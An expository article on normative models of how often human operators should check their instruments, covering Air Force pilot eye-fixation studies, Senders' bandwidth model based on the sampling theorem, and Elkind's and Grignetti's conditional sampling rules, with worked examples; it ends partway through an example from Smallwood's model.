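# How often operators should check their instruments: normative models of sampling and their limits

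## The problem of dividing attention among instruments

Models of instrument sampling describe mathematically how often an operator should look at each of a machine's displays. Engineers and psychologists began building them in the 1950s, mostly for aircraft cockpits, and researchers now use them as benchmarks for people who monitor automated systems.

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant monitors four dials, which show the temperature and pressure of a reactor, the flow of its coolant and the level of a storage tank. The temperature fluctuates from second to second, while the tank takes hours to fill. A computer works the valves, and the operator is there to notice when something goes wrong. She can read only one dial at a time, so the pressure may pass its limit while she is reading the temperature, and she will not know until she next checks it. She knows that checking the reactor only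 once a shift would be dangerous and that she need not check the tank every two seconds, but she cannot use common sense to choose an exact interval within that wide range.

Engineers call her job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A pilot with the autopilot on is a supervisor in this sense. Someone who steers by hand has to look in order to steer, but an automated process continues whether or not the supervisor is looking, so deciding when to look becomes a separate part of the job. Researchers use "check", "look" and "sample" interchangeably for one act of observing.

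### One source at a time

The constraint is partly anatomical. People see fine detail only with the fovea, the small central patch of the retina, so operators have to look directly at a dial to read it. Peripheral vision can detect a needle that suddenly swings, but it isn't sharp enough to read the needle's position.

The modellers also applied the same limit to attention itself. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) treated the observer as a single channel that deals with one source at a time while the others wait. (John Senders, an engineering psychologist, wrote much of the early theory.) Their evidence went back to 1822, when the astronomer Bessel considered why observers differed in timing stars. They listened to a clock and judged at what point between two ticks a star crossed a line in the telescope, and each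 made a different, constant error. Bessel suggested that nobody can compare an impression on the eye with one on the ear in the same instant, and that people take different times to carry one over to the other. Much later, Telford found that when two stimuli follow each other too closely, the response to the second comes up to 150 milliseconds late. Welford proposed that this happens because the brain cannot organise two responses at once.

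The psychologist Donald Hebb thought that others had exaggerated the unity of attention. He reasoned that people argue while they drive, and both seem to require attention. Senders and his colleagues replied that rapid switching is easy to mistake for doing two things at once. Their reply is hard to test, since fast enough switching would look like real sharing. But the distinction matters little for dials spread across a panel, because the eyes have to move between them anyway.

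### What the Air Force films recorded

Between 1949 and 1954 the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio filmed pilots' eyes in flight to find out how they divided their gaze. For the third report in the series, *Eye Fixations of Aircraft Pilots*, Fitts, Jones and Milton (1949) recorded forty pilots on ground-controlled approaches, in which a controller on the ground talks the pilot down to land. They filmed each pilot's face in a mirror fixed to the middle of the instrument panel, and a hood kept the pilot from seeing outside the cockpit. Each pilot flew two approaches and was filmed twice on each, for thirty seconds about four and a half miles from touchdown and for another thirty at a mile and a half. Film readers then matched each frame against reference photographs of the same pilot looking at each instrument.

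The average pilot made 93 looks a minute, each about two thirds of a second long including the time to move the eyes.

| Instrument | What it shows | Looks per minute | Seconds per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional gyro | Heading | 33.3 | 0.90 |
| Gyro horizon | Pitch and roll | 20.6 | 0.56 |
| Airspeed indicator | Speed through the air | 18.2 | 0.57 |
| Vertical speed indicator | Rate of climb or descent | 6.2 | 0.47 |
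| Altimeter | Height | 4.7 | 0.39 |
| Turn and bank indicator | Rate of turn, sideslip | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Engine panel | Several engine gauges | 2.6 | 0.88 |

Pilots spent about 49 percent of their time looking at the directional gyro and 85 percent looking at the three instruments they used most, including the gyro. Ninety-three looks of 0.67 seconds each fill a minute, so a pilot who wanted another look at the altimeter had to give up a look at something else.

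The Air Force psychologists assumed that the frequency of looks at an instrument indicates how important it is, and that their duration indicates how difficult it is to read. *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (Senders, Carbonell and Ward, 1969) quotes this passage from their series. The interpretation became influential, and designers later used the results to put the most-watched instruments in the middle of the standard panel.

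The assumption about duration holds up fairly well. As the pilots neared the runway, their looks at the directional gyro lengthened from a little over 0.8 seconds to about 1.0, while the number of looks hardly rose. Fitts and colleagues thought that pilots were holding their heading more precisely and so had to read the dial more exactly. Milton, McIntosh and Cole (1952), in *Fixations During Day and Night GCA Approaches*, filmed fifteen instructor pilots by infrared light and found that looks at the airspeed indicator also lengthened at night, from an average of 0.54 seconds by day to 0.70. The assumption may not hold for every instrument, however, because the long looks at the engine panel may only mean that the film readers counted a whole group of gauges as one instrument.

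Frequency is a less reliable sign of importance. In the same night flights, looks at the gyro horizon fell from about 17 a minute to 9. Longer looks at other dials probably left less time for the horizon, since it is unlikely to matter only half as much in the dark. Panel layout may also affect how often pilots look at an instrument. When Milton and his co-authors tested a rearranged panel, their pilots looked at the vertical speed indicator about 23 times a minute by day, against 6 for the forty pilots of 1949. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed in experience, but both flew the same kind of approach.

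*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) recounts a rival explanation from the psychologist Neville Moray, who suggested that pilots may have looked most often at certain instruments because those pointers moved fastest, regardless of the instruments' importance. Nobody could settle the matter from the films, because the Air Force team had recorded the pilots' eyes but not the pointers. Clement, Graham and Best (1967) instead used the dynamics of the aircraft and its pilot to calculate how fast each reading should have varied. In straight and level flight, pilots looked at the gyro horizon, altimeter and directional gyro at roughly three or four times the calculated frequencies. But no single relation held across all the manoeuvres, and the test was weak because the calculations themselves needed estimates of how often the pilots looked.

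These pilots were also flying by hand, which makes them harder to compare with operators who only supervise. Senders and colleagues pointed out in 1969 that someone who controls a process closely sees smaller deviations but may have to look more often to keep them small. A needle can therefore stay still because the pilot checks it often and corrects any deviation.

### From counting looks to judging them

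Even if the films had recorded every pointer perfectly, they would not have shown how often the pilots should have looked. Some of the forty pilots averaged fewer than 60 looks a minute and some nearly 130, and we can't tell from the counts which of them were right. Copying the most experienced pilots would not have helped either, because Fitts and colleagues found no significant relation between experience and the rate of looking, though the pilots' total flying time ranged from 700 to 5,000 hours.

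Senders wrote in the 1950s that with every new instrument on the aircraft panel, people feared overloading the pilot's eyes, and that nobody could confirm or dismiss the fear without a way to calculate the load. To calculate it, aircraft designers needed to derive the rate of looking from the instruments and the task.

A descriptive model is an account of what operators do, such as "Pilots on this approach look at the heading 33 times a minute." A normative model specifies what an operator should do, given a goal and some costs, and it can be right even if nobody behaves that way. When people depart from a normative model, they may be checking their instruments poorly, or the modeller may have put in the wrong goal or costs. As Moray later argued, even an operator who checks at the optimal rate can miss failures.

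### Describing what the operator watches

The models describe a display in statistical terms. For example, an airspeed needle in gusty air might wander around an average of 120 knots. Its exact path is unpredictable, but the typical size of its departures from the average, called the standard deviation or σ, can be measured. If σ is 4 knots and the readings follow the normal bell curve, the needle is between 116 and 124 knots about two thirds of the time and outside 112 to 128 knots about one twentieth of the time.

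The models use bandwidth, W, to describe how fast a signal varies, which the standard deviation doesn't measure. W is the highest frequency, in cycles per second, at which the signal varies appreciably. If a needle's motion combines a slow swing that repeats every twenty seconds with a quicker one that repeats every five, W is the frequency of the quicker swing, 0.2 cycles per second. Senders' rule requires at least two looks per cycle of the fastest motion, so an operator would look at this needle at least every two and a half seconds. A second needle with the same σ and a tenth of the bandwidth would stray just as far, but more slowly.

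Autocorrelation, ρ, measures how well the present value predicts a later one. It starts at 1 for no delay at all and, for a signal like this one, sinks towards zero as the delay grows. Say that ρ is 0.8 at a delay of two seconds and that the needle now stands 8 knots above its average. The best forecast for two seconds later is 0.8 × 8, or 6.4 knots above. For a bell-curve signal the error of that forecast has a standard deviation of

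σ√(1 − ρ²) = 4 × √(1 − 0.64) = 2.4 knots.

Once ρ has dropped to zero, the old reading no longer helps predict the current value. The best forecast is the average, and the error is back to the full 4 knots. This happens quickly in a high-bandwidth signal.

In the 1966 account of attention by Senders and colleagues, observers become less and less certain about a source after they look away, partly because it changes and partly because they forget what they saw. When their uncertainty passes some critical level, they look again.

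A machine that either works or does not is described instead by its failure rate, λ, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. A coolant pump with a λ of 0.001 fails on average once in a thousand hours. If the rate is constant, the chance that the pump has failed within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or about 9.5 percent for a hundred hours. A constant rate also implies that an old pump is no more likely than a new one to fail in the next hour. This simplifies the mathematics but is often not true of pumps.

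### What a model of checking needs

To calculate how often an operator should look at a source, the modeller needs four inputs. One is how fast the source changes (W) or fails (λ). Another is the loss caused by late detection. Ten minutes over the pressure limit may be a disaster in a reactor, while ten minutes over the fill mark of a storage tank may cause only a small spill. When the loss grows steadily with time, the models use k for the loss per hour that a failure goes undetected. This is close to what the Air Force psychologists meant by importance. The number of looks is an ambiguous measure of importance because operators have reason to look often at a source that matters, that changes fast, or both.

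The quantity c represents everything the operator gives up to make one check. In the cockpit of 1949, that was two thirds of a second and the chance to see what happened on the other dials during that time. For a plant operator who has to walk to the pump, it might be a quarter of an hour. Checking twice as often roughly halves the average delay before the operator finds a failure, but doubles the total given up to make checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on c and k, so the operator can't choose a rate without them.

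The modeller must also know what a check reveals. An operator can read a dial for its exact value or only to see whether the needle is inside its limits, which Senders and colleagues called check-reading. In their theory a more exact reading takes longer, so this input also affects c. Some checks reveal less than they seem to; for example, a pump can hum normally while moving no coolant.

Tracking the temperature needle and watching for a coolant pump failure are different tasks, and different families of models deal with them. The needle moves continuously, so each look gives new information, and the last reading helps predict the next for as long as the autocorrelation lasts. The pump looks the same at every check until it fails, so the last check establishes only that it had not failed by then. The chance that it has failed since depends on the time since that check multiplied by the failure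 rate, λ. An operator who checks the pump every hour will find nothing wrong about 999 times in a thousand.

Many real jobs fall between the two, since an operator often watches a moving needle only to catch it crossing a limit. One cockpit can also involve both tasks. Clement and colleagues suggested that pilots fly by the gyros but scan the engine gauges for readings past some threshold, and they looked for a laboratory parallel in an experiment by Mackworth, Kaplan and Metlay. Six people watched a slowly turning pointer and tried to detect half-second pauses, which came at irregular intervals, on average 7.6 times a minute in one condition and 1.8 in another. They looked at the pointer roughly 30 to 70 times a minute, or four to nine times the higher of those rates. Each missed pause is a fixed loss because it can't be detected once it ends, whereas the loss from a broken pump keeps growing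 until someone checks it.

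## Senders' bandwidth model

Senders took his rule for continuously moving needles from communication engineering. The mathematician Claude Shannon had worked out how often a transmitter must sample a varying signal so that a receiver can recover it. Senders recalled that he suddenly saw what this meant for visual scanning while re-reading Shannon (quoted in Eisma, 2021, *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*). Most researchers at the time assumed that an operator attends to one thing continuously. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom*, instead described an operator who samples several instruments in turn.

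### The sampling theorem

Suppose a needle swings as a sine wave, once every four seconds, so that W is 0.25 cycles per second. An operator who looks every four seconds finds it at the same point each time and concludes that it is still. To an operator who looks every three seconds, the needle seems to swing more slowly than it does. If her first look finds it at the centre and rising, her next four find it at the bottom, the centre, the top and the centre again. Those readings fit a needle that swings once every twelve seconds. Engineers call this false slow wave an alias.

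A sine wave of known frequency has two unknowns, its height and its timing. Two readings per cycle are almost enough to determine both, but readings exactly half a cycle apart might all be taken as the needle passes the centre. Taking slightly more than two readings per cycle avoids this.

The sampling theorem extends this to any signal that is a sum of sine waves. If none of them has a frequency above W, evenly spaced samples at 2W a second (strictly, a little faster) fix the whole curve, including the parts between the samples. The formula for rebuilding it is

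f(t) = Σ f(n/2W) × sin(π(2Wt − n)) / (π(2Wt − n)),

where n numbers the samples. The formula multiplies each reading by a ripple that equals 1 at the moment of that reading and 0 at the moment of every other one. Added together, the ripples give back the original signal. Eisma demonstrates this with a simulated needle that combines a slow swing at 0.03 cycles per second with a quick one at 0.48. Samples taken 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 times a second all produce a wrong curve, while one sample a second, just above twice 0.48, recovers the right one.

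### From looks to workload

Senders imagined an ideal observer who wants to reconstruct the path of every needle. This observer must look at each instrument at a rate, F, of at least 2W.

The length of each look depends on how exactly the observer has to read. Let A be the signal's root-mean-square (rms) amplitude, which for a needle wandering around its average is the same as the standard deviation σ, and let E be the rms error that the task permits. Shannon's theory gives the rate at which such a signal produces information as

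2W × log₂(A/E) bits per second,

where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Spread over 2W looks a second, that comes to log₂(A/E) bits per look. The airspeed needle described earlier had a σ of 4 knots and a W of 0.2. If the pilot must know the speed to within 1 knot, each look has to take in log₂4, or 2 bits. If he must know it to within half a knot, each look has to take in 3.

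To turn bits into seconds, Senders used a finding of the psychologists Hick and Hyman, that reaction time rises in a straight line with the information in a signal, at least under some conditions. In older data from Merkel, people took 0.187 seconds to react when only one signal was possible and 0.622 seconds when there were ten. Senders assumed that looking follows the same pattern, so that the duration of a look is

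D = K × log₂(A/E) + C.

K is the time needed to take in one bit, and C is the time for the eye movement and the shortest possible look. Senders and colleagues later thought 0.2 seconds was reasonable for K. With C at 0.1 seconds, a pilot who reads the airspeed to within a knot needs to look for 0.5 seconds each time.

The share of time that an instrument takes up is frequency times duration:

T = F × D = 2W × [K × log₂(A/E) + C].

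For the airspeed needle this is 0.4 × 0.5, or a fifth of the pilot's time.

Looking more often than 2W does not help this observer. Successive readings then resemble each other, so each look brings less new information. The signal still produces the same number of bits per second, so the observer spends the same time taking them in, but every extra look adds another C. In Senders' model, 2W is therefore the rate that takes the least time as well as the lowest one that works.

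The total workload is the sum of T over all the instruments. If the sum is below 1, the observer has time to spare and can monitor another dial if its T is no larger than the remainder. Designers who worried about overloading the pilot's eyes could use this sum to check a cockpit before anyone built it, estimating W and A from the dynamics of the aircraft and E from the requirements of the flight.

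Summing the load across instruments treats each one as an independent source of information. In a real aircraft, a bank soon changes the heading, so the reading on one instrument partly predicts the reading on another, and the sum tends to overstate the load.

### A panel of four dials

In his early experiments Senders used four dials with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second. The needles all moved over the same range, so the model gives every look the same length.

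| Bandwidth, W | Looks per second, 2W | Seconds between looks | Share of all looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 7% |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 3.13 | 13% |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 27% |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 53% |
| All four: 1.20 | 2.40 | | 100% |

The four dials require 2.4 looks a second, which gives the observer about 0.42 seconds for each look, including the eye movement. From the experiments they knew of, Senders and colleagues estimated that an average look takes about 0.40 seconds, also including the eye movement. At that rate, an observer can make 2.5 looks a second and handle a total bandwidth of 1.25. The four dials would then take up 96 percent of the observer's time, and a fifth would fit only if its bandwidth were 0.05 or less.

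This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 0.40 seconds per look. The pilots Fitts filmed in 1949 averaged 0.67 seconds, and at that rate an operator would need 1.6 seconds of looking in every second to keep up with the same panel.

Even at 0.40 seconds a look, the sum does not show whether the observer can check every dial on time. The dial at 0.64 is due for a look every 0.78 seconds, so a 0.40-second look leaves only 0.38 seconds before the next one, which is too short for a look at another dial. Evenly spaced looks are possible only if each takes 0.39 seconds or less. The observer can then give every second look to the 0.64 dial, every fourth to the 0.32 dial, every eighth to the 0.16 dial and every sixteenth to the 0.08 dial. A sum below 1 is therefore necessary but does not guarantee that each dial is checked on time. Later queueing models address what happens when two dials are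 due at once.

### The order of the looks

Senders didn't suppose that people follow such a timetable. For the order of looks he assumed a random sequence in which only the overall frequencies matter. The chance that any given look falls on dial a is

Pₐ = Fₐ / ΣF,

whichever dial the observer looked at before. The chance that two consecutive looks go from a to b is Pₐ × P_b, and the chance of a move between them in either direction is 2 × Pₐ × P_b. For the two fastest dials on the panel this is 2 × 0.27 × 0.53, or 28 percent of all pairs of consecutive looks.

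The result is useful as a baseline. Two instruments that each get many looks will have many moves between them by chance alone, so a pilot who often moves back and forth between them may not be following a deliberate scanning pattern. Senders expected look frequencies to account for much of what others had reported about transitions, and expected more room for deliberate patterns on panels where the frequencies were nearly equal.

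A random sequence sometimes puts two looks at the same dial in a row. The eyes don't move in between, so a camera records one long look. The number of separate looks on the film is therefore lower than the true number, and their length greater:

recorded frequency = Fₐ × (1 − Pₐ)

recorded duration = Dₐ / (1 − Pₐ)

recorded moves between a and b = 2 × Pₐ × P_b / (1 − ΣP²).

In the last formula, ΣP² is the chance that two consecutive looks fall on the same dial. For the four-dial panel, it is 38 percent.

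These corrections are large. An observer who looks at the 0.64 dial 1.28 times a second, for 0.42 seconds each time, will appear on film to look 0.60 times a second for 0.89 seconds each time. The figures for the 0.08 dial hardly change. If the observer looks at the fastest dial eight times as often as the slowest, the film will show a ratio of only four to one. Moves between the two fastest dials rise from 28 percent of all moves to 46 percent of those recorded. If the Air Force's pilots sometimes looked at the directional gyro twice in a row, their looks at it seemed longer partly because the camera recorded two looks as one.

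But the film can't show whether anyone looked at the same dial twice in a row. Senders and colleagues corrected their measurements using values of P calculated from the bandwidths, which raised the rate for the fastest dial from 0.49 to 0.82 looks per second. If their observers took one long look where, under the theory, they would take two short ones, the correction made the rate of looking appear to rise more steeply with bandwidth than it did.

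A random order also conflicts with the sampling theorem, which assumes evenly spaced samples. The 0.08 Hz dial gets one look in fifteen on average, and its looks should be no more than 6.25 seconds apart. With a random order, the chance that fifteen looks in a row go elsewhere is (14/15)¹⁵, so more than a third of the gaps will be too long. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) accordingly lists two models, a periodic one and a "random constrained" one. Senders later called the periodic sampler a "simple and unrealistic model of human behaviour."

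### Reading a needle's speed

A person who looks at a dial for half a second can often see which way the needle is moving and how fast. The engineer Lawrence Fogel showed that an observer who reads both position and velocity needs only W looks a second, half as many as one who reads only position.

The sine wave's two unknowns are its height and timing, and one look can now supply two numbers, the needle's position and its speed. Suppose the needle that swings every four seconds is 3 units above its centre and rising at 6.28 units a second. A sine wave of that period has a top speed of 2π/4, or 1.57, times its height. Dividing 6.28 by 1.57 gives 4, so the height of the swing is √(3² + 4²), or 5 units. The same two numbers fix the timing, so the operator can rebuild the wave from one look per cycle.

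On the four-dial panel the observer would need 1.2 looks a second instead of 2.4, but the workload would fall by less than half. The signals still produce the same number of bits per second, so each look has to take in twice as much, and the observer saves only the fixed time C for each look avoided. If C is 0.1 seconds of the original 0.40-second look, halving the number of looks lowers the workload from 96 percent to 84 percent.

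The saving will also differ between dials. Senders and colleagues pointed out that people see fast movement more easily than slow, and that a slow needle may not move noticeably during one short look. An observer might therefore need only W looks a second at the fast dials but still 2W at the slow ones. With Fogel's extension, the theory is compatible with any rate between W and 2W, which makes it harder to refute.

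### Rebuilding a signal and checking its limits

An operator who logs readings so that someone can later plot the curve needs to reconstruct the signal. Most operators only check whether the needle is above, below or within its limits (check-reading), and the sampling theorem does not specify how often they should do this.

Sampling at a rate of 2W is sometimes far too often. Suppose the airspeed limits are 16 knots either side of the average, which is four times the standard deviation. The needle will be outside them for about six seconds in every hundred thousand, so the pilot has little reason to check it every two and a half seconds. Even with limits of 8 knots, the needle is inside about 95 percent of the time, so the pilot usually learns little by checking. Finding out whether the needle is below, within or above those limits provides about 0.3 bits per look, compared with 2 bits for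 a reading to the nearest knot.

The model's sampling rate can also be too low. A needle that swings 10 units either side of its centre, with limits at 9, spends 29 percent of its time beyond them. Two looks half a cycle apart catch it at equal distances on opposite sides, so either both find it outside the limits or, in about seven cycles out of ten, neither does. A mathematician may be able to work out from the readings that the needle passed 9, but an operator who only compares each reading with the limit will miss it.

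The formula for reconstructing the signal at any moment uses readings from both before and after that moment, and the operator doesn't have the later ones yet. For a signal with equal power at all frequencies up to W, the autocorrelation reaches zero at a lag of 1/(2W) seconds. Just before each look, an observer who samples 2W times per second therefore has no better forecast of the needle's position than its long-run average. This is a serious limitation for an operator who may have to shut down a reactor, though not for someone drawing the curve afterward.

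Senders and colleagues conceded much of this in their 1966 report for NASA. They wrote that the observers in the earlier experiments had been check-reading, not reconstructing signals. The observers looked at each signal at a rate proportional to its bandwidth because all the signals had the same power and the same limits, which made the proportionality "a logical necessity". It would have failed with unequal powers or limits, a restriction missing from the 1964 paper.

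Needles with equal power stray equally far, and with equal limits they spend the same share of their time outside them. If their motions also have the same general character, a film of the 0.08 dial played at eight times its speed would look just like the 0.64 dial. Any sensible rule for when to check the slow needle will therefore suit the fast one if all its intervals are divided by eight, as long as each look is short. Even an observer who didn't know Shannon's sampling theorem, and looked again whenever she began to worry about a dial, would look in proportion to bandwidth.

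The proportion is therefore weak evidence for the sampling theorem. The theorem's own prediction is a multiplier of 2, and Eisma and colleagues report a reasonably close slope of 2.44 for the four-dial experiment, but these observers were not doing the task for which the theorem gives 2. Designers can still use the equations where people read values continuously, or where all the dials have similar powers and limits. Otherwise they would have to replace 2W with a rate based on the chance that the needle will leave its limits, which depends on where it was at the last look.

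### Cutoff, memory and stationarity

The theorem requires a signal with no power above W. Senders could arrange this in the laboratory by driving each dial with a sum of more than forty sine waves, none with a frequency above W. In natural signals, power tends to fall off gradually as frequency rises. If the power of a needle's motion at frequency f is proportional to 1/(1 + (f/0.05)²), for example, it never reaches zero, so strictly no finite rate of looking is enough to reconstruct the motion.

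Senders and colleagues dealt with this by setting the cutoff at the frequency where the signal's power falls to that of the permitted error. If the permitted error has a tenth of the power of the slowest swings, the cutoff for this needle is 0.15 cycles per second, and the observer needs 0.3 looks a second. If the permitted error has a hundredth of that power, the cutoff is 0.50 cycles per second, and the observer needs one look a second. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, this tenfold drop in error power means reading the needle about three times as precisely, and it takes more than three times as many looks.

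In Senders' original equations, precision affects only how long each look lasts, not how often the observer looks. The equations also give the wrong result when the permitted error is as large as the signal. The observer could then ignore the dial, as the 1966 report points out, but the formula for T still gives 2W × C rather than zero.

Rebuilding a signal also takes memory, because the formula combines many readings. The ideal observer remembers them all, but a real observer looks at other dials about fourteen times between two looks at the 0.08 dial. Senders and colleagues reasoned that people will return to slow dials sooner than the model predicts because they forget earlier readings. People who are already fully loaded can do this only by neglecting the fast dials. The six-dial experiments found this pattern, though Senders and colleagues thought small differences in signal power might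 also have produced it.

The model also assumes that each signal is stationary, keeping the same W and power throughout, and that the observer knows both values. One signal changed by accident during the six-dial experiments, when the fastest dial stopped working while the researchers were filming a student. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 9 in the third, and didn't stop altogether until the tenth. The model prescribes no looks at a dead dial, because its W is zero, but she could find out that the dial was dead only by looking at it.

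A signal that speeds up is more dangerous because of aliasing. An operator who looks every three seconds is looking often enough for a needle with a bandwidth of up to about 0.17 cycles per second. If the needle begins to swing at 0.25 cycles per second, her readings will fit a slower swing with a period of twelve seconds, and she will have no reason to look more often unless she notices how fast the needle is moving.

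## Timing the next look by the last reading

A pilot who finds the airspeed needle in the middle of its range can wait longer before checking it again than one who finds it a knot below the limit. Senders' bandwidth model gives both pilots the same interval between looks. In their 1966 report for NASA, Senders and colleagues also set out several models of conditional sampling, in which the operator uses the last reading to decide when to look next. These models apply to check-reading.

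### Elkind's rule

Jerome Elkind, one of the report's co-authors, looked for the longest interval between looks that keeps the chance of an excursion acceptably small. He assumed that each look gives the needle's exact position but not its speed, and that the readings follow a bell curve.

Suppose the operator reads the needle at Y, measured from its average. As in the earlier airspeed example, the best forecast after a delay τ is the reading times the autocorrelation, ρ(τ)Y. The old reading accounts for a fraction ρ(τ)² of the needle's variance (the square of its standard deviation). The rest is the variance of the forecast error:

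σ²(1 − ρ(τ)²).

As the delay grows, the forecast moves back towards the average while the spread around it widens. The operator looks again when the chance that the needle is beyond the limit L reaches a tolerated value, q. Let n be the number of standard deviations that leaves a fraction q in the upper tail of the bell curve, so that n is 2.33 when q is 1 percent. The next look is due at the first delay for which

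ρ(τ)Y + nσ√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L.

Squaring this gives a quadratic equation in ρ. The larger root is the useful one, because autocorrelation falls with time and therefore reaches the larger value first:

ρ(τ) = [LY + nσ√(Y² + n²σ² − L²)] / (Y² + n²σ²).

Elkind's example was random noise passed through a simple electrical filter, for which ρ(τ) = exp(−τ/α). The time constant α shows how long a reading stays useful. Suppose α is 10 seconds, the limit is 2σ and q is 1 percent. If the operator finds the needle at its average, Y is zero and the rule reduces to 2.33√(1 − ρ²) = 2. This gives ρ = 0.51, and the correlation falls to that value after 6.7 seconds.

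If she finds the needle at 1σ, halfway to the limit, the formula gives a ρ of 0.876 and an interval of 1.3 seconds. By then the forecast is 0.876σ and the spread around it is 0.48σ, so the forecast plus 2.33 spreads equals the limit of 2σ. At 1.5σ, the interval is 0.3 seconds, less than the 0.4 seconds that Senders and colleagues estimated for an average look, so in practice she would keep watching the dial until the needle fell back.

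The equation covers only an upper limit, so an operator who reads the needle at 1σ below average can wait 13.7 seconds before looking again. Most dials also have a lower limit. If that limit is at −2σ, the 1 percent is split between two tails, and the interval after a reading at the average drops from 6.7 seconds to 4.6.

An operator who follows the rule looks most often when the needle is near its limit, so extreme values make up a larger share of her readings than of the signal. Senders and colleagues also expected her looks to last longer near the limit, where she has to read more exactly. Long looks should therefore be followed by short gaps before the next look, which experimenters can check in eye-movement records.

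### How much the tolerated chance decides

The intervals depend heavily on the tolerance, q. With the same needle at its average, the interval is 2.7 seconds for a tolerance of 0.1 percent, 6.7 seconds for 1 percent and 14.8 seconds for 2 percent. At 2.3 percent it becomes infinite.

This happens because the needle spends 2.3 percent of its time beyond 2σ. As the last reading goes out of date, the chance of an excursion rises towards that figure but never exceeds it. If q is 2.3 percent or more, the rule never triggers another look. In general, a reading at the average never triggers another look if L is at or beyond nσ. With L at 2σ and q at 5 percent, the same is true of any reading below 1.14σ.

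Elkind thought the infinite interval made sense, since the chance that the needle is beyond its limit stays within the tolerance even if nobody looks. But over an hour the needle would be beyond its limit for about 82 seconds, and the operator would notice none of it. Elkind described q as the probability of failing to detect that the signal has passed its limit. Strictly, q is the probability that the needle is beyond the limit at the next look, when the operator will see it. Keeping q small does not limit the total time that excursions go unnoticed.

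The 1966 report suggests in its introduction that q should come from costs. The cost of a look and the cost of a reading outside the limits together determine the probability at which looking becomes worthwhile. For example, if a look costs one unit and catching an excursion saves a hundred, looking is worthwhile once the chance of an excursion exceeds 1 percent. Elkind's derivation doesn't include those costs, so the analyst has to supply q. Waiting ten seconds after an average reading is too long if the analyst sets q at 1 percent, but too short if q is 2 percent.

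In their 1969 report, Senders and colleagues added a maximum interval, which ends when a new reading would be statistically independent of the old one. This removes the infinite intervals, but the maximum doesn't follow from q. An operator who tolerates 5 percent would look again when the chance is still only 2.3 percent. The filtered noise also never becomes fully independent of its past, so the analyst has to decide when it is close enough. Treating a ρ of 0.05 as zero gives a maximum of 30 seconds, and treating 0.01 as zero gives 46 seconds.

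### Crossings between looks

Elkind's rule concerns where the needle is at one instant. It does not count a crossing if the needle passes the limit, say, three seconds after one look and returns before the next look.

For the filtered noise in the example, these crossings outnumber the ones that the rule counts. Suppose the needle reaches the limit before the next look. Because the signal tends to return to its average, its forecast from there lies below the limit, so the needle is more likely than not to be back inside when the operator looks. Since a needle that reaches the limit is still beyond it at the next look less than half the time, a 1 percent chance of finding it outside means a more than 2 percent chance that it reached the limit during the interval.

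Whether a brief crossing matters depends on the machine. A storage tank may need no attention if its level briefly rises past the fill mark and settles again, but a few seconds of excess pressure can crack a pipe. To keep the chance of any crossing below 1 percent, the operator would have to look sooner than Elkind's rule requires.

### Grignetti's variants

Elkind's equations gave no convenient formula for how the intervals would be distributed over a long period of monitoring. Senders and colleagues wanted one for their analysis of instruments that compete for attention, so their co-author Mario Grignetti tried two other rules.

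Under his first rule, the operator looks when the chance of finding the needle beyond its limit is greatest. After a reading between the average and the limit, that chance rises as the spread widens and later falls as the forecast returns to the average. It peaks when

ρ(τ) = Y/L.

A reading of 1σ with a limit of 2σ gives a ρ of 0.5 and an interval of 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds under Elkind's rule. After a reading at or below the average, there is no such peak, and the operator waits until the autocorrelation has fallen to zero, which Grignetti assumed happens at some definite delay.

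This rule doesn't require a value for q, but the chance that the needle is beyond the limit at the next look rises with the last reading, from 4.2 percent after a reading of 1σ to 9.3 percent after 1.5σ. The timing would suit an operator who could look only once and wanted the best chance of catching an excursion, but it is too late for one who wants to keep the risk low throughout.

Grignetti's second rule calls for a look as soon as the chance reaches its long-run value, which for a limit of 2σ is 2.3 percent. The condition is

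ρ(τ) = 2LY / (L² + Y²),

which is Elkind's equation with n set to L/σ. The signal and its limit now determine q, whatever an excursion would cost. A limit at 1σ implies a tolerance of 16 percent and a limit at 3σ a tolerance of 0.13 percent, even if the first protects a reactor and the second a storage tank.

The three rules give these intervals, in seconds, for the same needle:

| Last reading | Elkind, q = 1% | Grignetti, long-run chance | Grignetti, peak chance |
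|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.7 | maximum interval | maximum interval |
| 0.5σ | 3.5 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| 1σ | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 1.5σ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

### Reading more exactly near the limit

Senders and colleagues also found a way to make the sampling theorem itself conditional. They let the permitted error shrink as the needle approaches its limit:

E² = K(L − Y)²,

where K is a constant that the analyst chooses. They illustrated this with a slow signal that carries a small, fast ripple. While the needle is near its average, the ripple can't push it past the limit, so the operator needs to look only often enough to follow the slow movement. Close to the limit the ripple matters, and she has to look often enough to follow that too.

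In the earlier example of a needle whose power falls off gradually, cutting the error power tenfold required raising the rate from 0.3 looks a second to 1. If the lower rate applies when the needle is at its average and the limit is 2σ away, the higher rate applies when the needle is at about 1.4σ, because its distance to the limit has shrunk by a factor of √10. The interval between looks then falls from 3.3 seconds to 1.

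The precision an operator needs at each point on a dial depends on what the operator uses it for. In an appendix to the report, Richard Smallwood sketched three cases. A driver needs to read an oil-pressure gauge exactly only near its danger level. Someone holding a course needs precision in a narrow region of the compass, and a pilot may want the same precision across the whole airspeed dial.

### Smallwood and the internal model

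Elkind and Grignetti both assumed that the operator reads the needle perfectly. In Smallwood's appendix, the operator sees the true position plus a random error, which tends to be smaller the longer the look lasts. The operator then does best to combine each new reading with a forecast from earlier ones.

Take the airspeed needle whose forecast was 6.4 knots above average, with an error of 2.4 knots. A quick glance, itself subject to an error of 1.2 knots, shows the needle 4 knots above. The weight on the new reading is the forecast's share of the total variance:

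2.4² / (2.4² + 1.2²) = 0.8.

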